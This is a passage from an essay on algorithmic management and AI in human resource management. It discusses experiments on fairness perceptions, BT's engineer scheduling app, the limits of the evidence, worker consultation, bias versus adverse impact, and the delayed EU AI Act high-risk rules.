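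Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per round. An AI that rated people by how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Workers' own ratings of their skill would have earned them about 28 cents, so the human managers were not especially generous. Yet workers under this AI did not rate their treatment as less fair on average, and their motivation did not fall significantly. When a human manager rated workers below their own view of their skill, they thought the rating much less fair, but this reaction was weaker under the AI.

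A second AI, which had learned from other people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid workers 11 cents, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. But the experiment can't rule out that the first AI reduced motivation just as much. The estimated fall in motivation was 0.07 under the first AI and 0.14 under the second, and the 95% interval for the first ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05.

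If the finding about fairness holds up, an employer can't assume a system is fair because nobody complains. Cappelli worries that workers will have complaints nobody can answer, but the workers in this study may never have felt the need to complain. In another group, a human manager saw the first AI's recommendation before giving the rating. Pay averaged 26 cents, and workers again judged fairness by whether the rating matched their own view of their skill. Having a person make the final decision may therefore make workers more likely to raise objections, as well as giving them someone to raise them with.

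### What short experiments miss about voice

Random assignment makes these experiments good at measuring how people react to an AI manager over an hour or so. They can show that a label changes how people see their job, or that people tolerate a low rating from software more readily than from a person. These reactions probably affect whether employees speak up in real jobs too.

The experiments can't show whether employees lose their voice, because the participants had little to lose. The Minecraft experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and workers could not talk to their manager or to one another. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out any collective resistance. The setup also ruled out Cappelli's remedy, in which the supervisor makes up for a bad Saturday the following week. In a job that lasts for years, people compare their pay, learn whose complaints get results, join unions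 and quit. Some might get used to an AI manager, while others might accept a low rating at first but object after receiving many.

Milanez studied consultation in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* by taking a simulated management system into three German manufacturing firms and letting workers there discuss its design. They agreed on designs that they expected to improve job quality while keeping the productivity gains. This is encouraging, but because the system was a simulation, nobody worked under the agreed designs.

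Researchers could test Cappelli's argument directly at a company with many similar branches. They would give every branch the same scheduling software, but let supervisors change the rota in only half of them, chosen at random. After a year, they would compare how many complaints employees made in each group, how many of those complaints led to a change, and how many employees left. Large retailers could run this test fairly cheaply, since they have the branches and already keep most of the records.

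## Safeguards for workers and who must provide them

In their abstract, Cappelli and Rogovsky call for guidance on where to use AI in HRM, but they name no specific safeguard. The measures below come from other work, including advice Cappelli gave four years earlier. Employers can adopt some of them alone, while others depend on workers taking part or on the law.

### Starting small and planning for complaints

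In the 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cappelli and Tambe advised firms to start with a low-stakes use, training suggestions, which the software bases on the courses that similar employees took next. Tambe said that much of data science is exploration, so a firm should find out what its data can support before anything serious depends on it. Cappelli also recommended spending money on combining the firm's data before hiring data scientists. He had heard of companies that made buying decisions jointly, so that the performance-management team couldn't buy a system whose data the hiring team couldn't use.

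This goes wrong if the suggestions become requirements, for example if managers begin to expect anyone seeking promotion to have taken the recommended course. Software that steers women towards the courses women took in the past would then influence who gets promoted, though nobody had tested it for that purpose. It also goes wrong if the employer moves on to pay and promotion without checking whether anyone took the courses or found them useful.

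Next, the firm tests the product on its own data, as Cappelli recommends for any product a firm buys. Few firms have enough staff for a conclusive result, as the hiring example showed, but even a small trial should reveal gross errors.

Skipping the test is an obvious failure, but testing only once is also risky. At BT, an algorithm that predicted whether a disused phone line would still work cut early faults from about 15% to 7 or 8%. But Wang, Skeete and Owusu (2022), in *Understanding the implications of artificial intelligence on field service operations*, found that most of the people who took it over didn't really understand it. Their managers couldn't detect its wrong results, and the original developers had to come back. When priorities changed, the managers added extra steps to override the algorithm instead of adjusting it. The algorithm assessed phone lines rather than people,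 but an HR department could easily have the same problems with a scoring tool.

Cappelli also tells employers to work out in advance what complaints a system will cause and how to handle them. For the Saturday rota, that means naming someone who can change it. Otherwise staff may stop complaining, and management could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

Even a clear explanation may not satisfy an employee. Cappelli imagines one who learns that she must work three Saturdays in a row because that suits the firm's needs, and who may still think it unfair even though the explanation is honest. Tambe mentions an idea from medicine, where an algorithm might make a decision but a person should deliver it to the patient. This is kinder, but it protects an employee only if that person can also reconsider the decision.

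Some complaints are hard to answer because managers don't know what changed. A senior developer at BT described how someone responsible for revenue could adjust a threshold in the phone-line system so that it ordered more engineer visits, which brought in slightly more money. The engineers' managers would see the workload rise without knowing why. To handle complaints properly, an employer therefore needs a record of who changed which setting, and when.

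### Letting workers help design the system

Berg and Johnston argue that workers should help design any system that schedules or evaluates them, and BT is their main example. Since the 1990s, BT had used AI to schedule its field engineers, who number more than 20,000 and install and repair its network. A central system sent each engineer a list of jobs. With the engineers' input, BT then built an app that recommends jobs instead. The software learns from past jobs, their outcomes and the notes attached to them. It gives each engineer a ranked list to choose from, which also reflects the company's current priorities. Engineers can plan their own routes, group jobs and swap them with teammates.

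Berg and Johnston cite findings by Wang and colleagues that productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental-health reasons fell by 36%. If the app caused both changes, BT achieved what Cappelli and Rogovsky hope for, which is more influence for workers along with higher output for the firm.

The original study leaves the cause of the 10% gain uncertain. Wang and colleagues credit the app in their text, but their summary of results lists a 10% increase in "resource productivity" under BT's whole scheduling programme, of which the app was only one part. The summary also lists better forecasts of demand and, in some parts of the business, a 17% cut in travel time. Engineers who spend less time driving will finish more jobs, regardless of who chooses the jobs.

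The fall in absence is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't give the number of absences, the period, or a comparison with engineers who didn't have the app. If absences fell from 25 to 16, for example, that would be a 36% drop. If absences occur independently, the standard error of the difference is about √(25 + 16) = 6.4, so a drop of 9 could easily be chance. A drop from 2,500 to 1,600 is also 36% and couldn't be chance, but it might still be due to a new counselling service or a change in how managers recorded sick leave.

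The evidence also comes from people close to the project. Wang and colleagues interviewed four leaders of the AI programmes and no field engineers. Owusu, one of the co-authors, worked at BT and was a core member of the team that developed the systems. The researchers acknowledge the risk to objectivity and checked their account against company records to reduce it. Owusu's two co-authors came from Cardiff University, though they had worked with him for over a decade. BT itself reported the performance figures.

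BT, a large company, gave its engineers some choice over their work and apparently lost no output, so efficient scheduling doesn't require total control. But without a randomised comparison, this single case can't show how much of the improvement came from that choice. It is even less informative about whether helping to design the system mattered, because the engineers got the choice and the design role together. BT normally runs a small trial before a full launch. If it had chosen the trial areas at random, it would have had a proper comparison at little extra cost.

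The engineers could also choose only among non-priority jobs. Some parts of the business fixed all of an engineer's tasks, while others fixed the first of the day and recommended the rest. The app also filtered out some inefficient choices, because BT's developers believed that complete freedom would reduce productivity. Most of the business cases for AI at BT rested on saving money, an estimated £400 million in total over ten years. Interviewees conceded that this could displace jobs. Letting engineers choose some of their jobs doesn't necessarily give them any say in how many engineers BT employs.

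Berg made the general case for participation in an interview with UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Workers know their own jobs best, she said, so they can identify which tasks to automate and which tools would help. When firms leave them out, the technology often works badly and workers feel less committed. She also cited European studies in which workers were most open to new technology in the countries with the strongest workplace consultation, the Nordic countries followed by Germany. Those countries differ from the rest of Europe in many other ways, such as how they treat people who lose their jobs, so consultation may not be the main reason.

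### Why job quality may be harder to protect than fairness

Public debate about AI in HRM focuses on discrimination. Charlwood and Guenole (2022), in *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes of artificial intelligence?*, consider that problem "eminently solvable" and worry more that AI will make jobs worse.

Cappelli and Rogovsky distinguish adverse impact from bias. In the United States, a selection tool has an adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.7, so the tool has an adverse impact. Psychologists call the tool biased only if its scores measure or predict performance differently for men and women. An American employer may legally use a tool with an adverse impact if the scores predict job performance and no equally effective alternative has a smaller impact.

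Designers can reduce the gap by removing anything statistically related to race or gender from the data, or by training the model to give balanced results. They can also use coarser scores, so that the 86 and the 92 in Cappelli's promotion example might count as a tie. But if the groups really differ on what the tool measures, closing the gap usually makes the scores less accurate, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

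"Eminently solvable" is a little too strong given later findings. The language models that Gao and colleagues tested stopped favouring White names after 2023, but most of the newer ones favoured Black names instead. Still, an employer can measure this kind of bias and has good reasons to reduce it, since a biased tool makes it lose good candidates and may lead to a lawsuit.

An employer may have no such reason to protect job quality. Charlwood and Guenole describe retail scheduling software that limits how many staff work enough hours to qualify for benefits, which leaves people with unstable hours and incomes. They also describe bars and restaurants that use software to monitor serving staff through security-camera footage. Better engineering won't solve these problems, because the software is doing what the employer wants.

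Charlwood and Guenole explain this with labour process theory, which holds that the pursuit of profit pushes firms to keep cutting labour costs and to monitor workers more closely. The theory fits their examples, but some of these come from press reports about a few large employers, and they accept that little research had examined how AI was used in HRM. BT is a partial counterexample, because it was also trying to cut costs when it gave its engineers more choice.

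Cappelli and Rogovsky look first to the HR profession, where they want staff to learn enough about data to question an AI system's recommendations. They also want HR professional bodies to set standards for explaining models, documenting training data and consulting the people affected. They doubt that voluntary standards will be enough, so they favour new laws and independent trade unions as well.

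### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, classes many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. It places duties on both the provider that supplies such a system and the "deployer" that uses it. In HRM the deployer is normally the employer, so an employer can't leave compliance entirely to its vendor.

As of December 2026, however, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and according to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment.

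The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards that providers need to demonstrate compliance would not have been ready in time. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that a system that meets these standards, once the EU has published them, will be presumed to comply. The delay therefore spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but workers must wait 16 months longer for the protection.

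The Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025 and already requires employers to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate these systems. That may help HR departments that can't interpret their own software, but it does little for the employees whom the software assesses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment also gives organisations more scope to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. An employer can't compare pass rates by ethnicity, for example, without knowing people's ethnicity.

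National law can protect workers more than the EU's AI Act does. Charlwood and Guenole note that in several European countries, employers need the agreement of worker representatives to introduce algorithmic management tools. Critics of the Act's 2021 draft feared that it would undermine such laws, and complained that it left employers to manage the risks themselves. Until December 2027, an employee at a German firm with a works council will get more protection from the council's co-decision rights than from the Act's high-risk rules.

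Charlwood and Guenole wrote in 2022 that civil rights law in the United States gave employers a strong reason to check hiring, promotion and pay tools for adverse impact, but did little to stop them from using AI to monitor and control people at work. They consider adverse impact a solvable problem and are more worried about monitoring and control. They also observe that employment law in most countries is poorly equipped to settle who is accountable when an AI system makes a decision.

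### Cost, delay and the ILO's position in 2026

An employer could reasonably object that all this is slow and expensive. Berg and Johnston accept that involving HR professionals lengthens development and requires those professionals to learn much more about AI, but consider it worthwhile. Tambe points out that the benefits of a data project are uncertain from the start, while the cost of assembling the data is high. Adding months of consultation makes such a project harder to justify.

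The objection is strongest for small firms. Berg and Johnston's two success stories are BT and a large multinational. Wang and colleagues note that few people understand both AI and the business, and that BT took two decades to develop such people, which may be a significant barrier for smaller companies. A firm with 30 employees that buys its scheduling software can't redesign it, but it can still ask the staff which settings they prefer and let a supervisor change the rota, which costs very little.

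Consultation can also save time later. BT's developers had to win over engineers who were used to their own spreadsheets and worried about their jobs. Wang and colleagues report that involving users early revealed these concerns and helped BT get its systems right the first time. This account comes largely from the people who ran the programmes, but a scheduling system that the engineers refused to use would have cost BT much more than consulting them.

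In *A moment of choice* (2026), his report to that year's International Labour Conference, ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo calls for clear and predictable rules on data use, transparency and accountability. He argues that such rules would protect workers' dignity and also give firms the certainty they need to invest. The late European standards illustrate the problem for firms, which were facing a deadline without knowing exactly how to meet it.

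Houngbo observes that AI systems now affect pay, working time and safety, which managers and workers have typically negotiated. He defends social dialogue as both a condition of legitimacy and a way to get better results, and says productivity tends to improve where workers are meaningfully involved in designing and introducing AI. Cappelli and Rogovsky make a similar argument, and the evidence for both has the same weakness. The factory trial in China supports them, but the studies of formal representation found much smaller effects, and none of them involved AI. Houngbo concedes that the evidence on productivity and working conditions is still partial.

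Cappelli and Rogovsky consider existing international labour standards, including those on dismissal and social dialogue, highly relevant to AI, and they are open to further guidance. But ILO conventions don't bind companies, so employees will usually benefit only if their own government passes and enforces the necessary laws.
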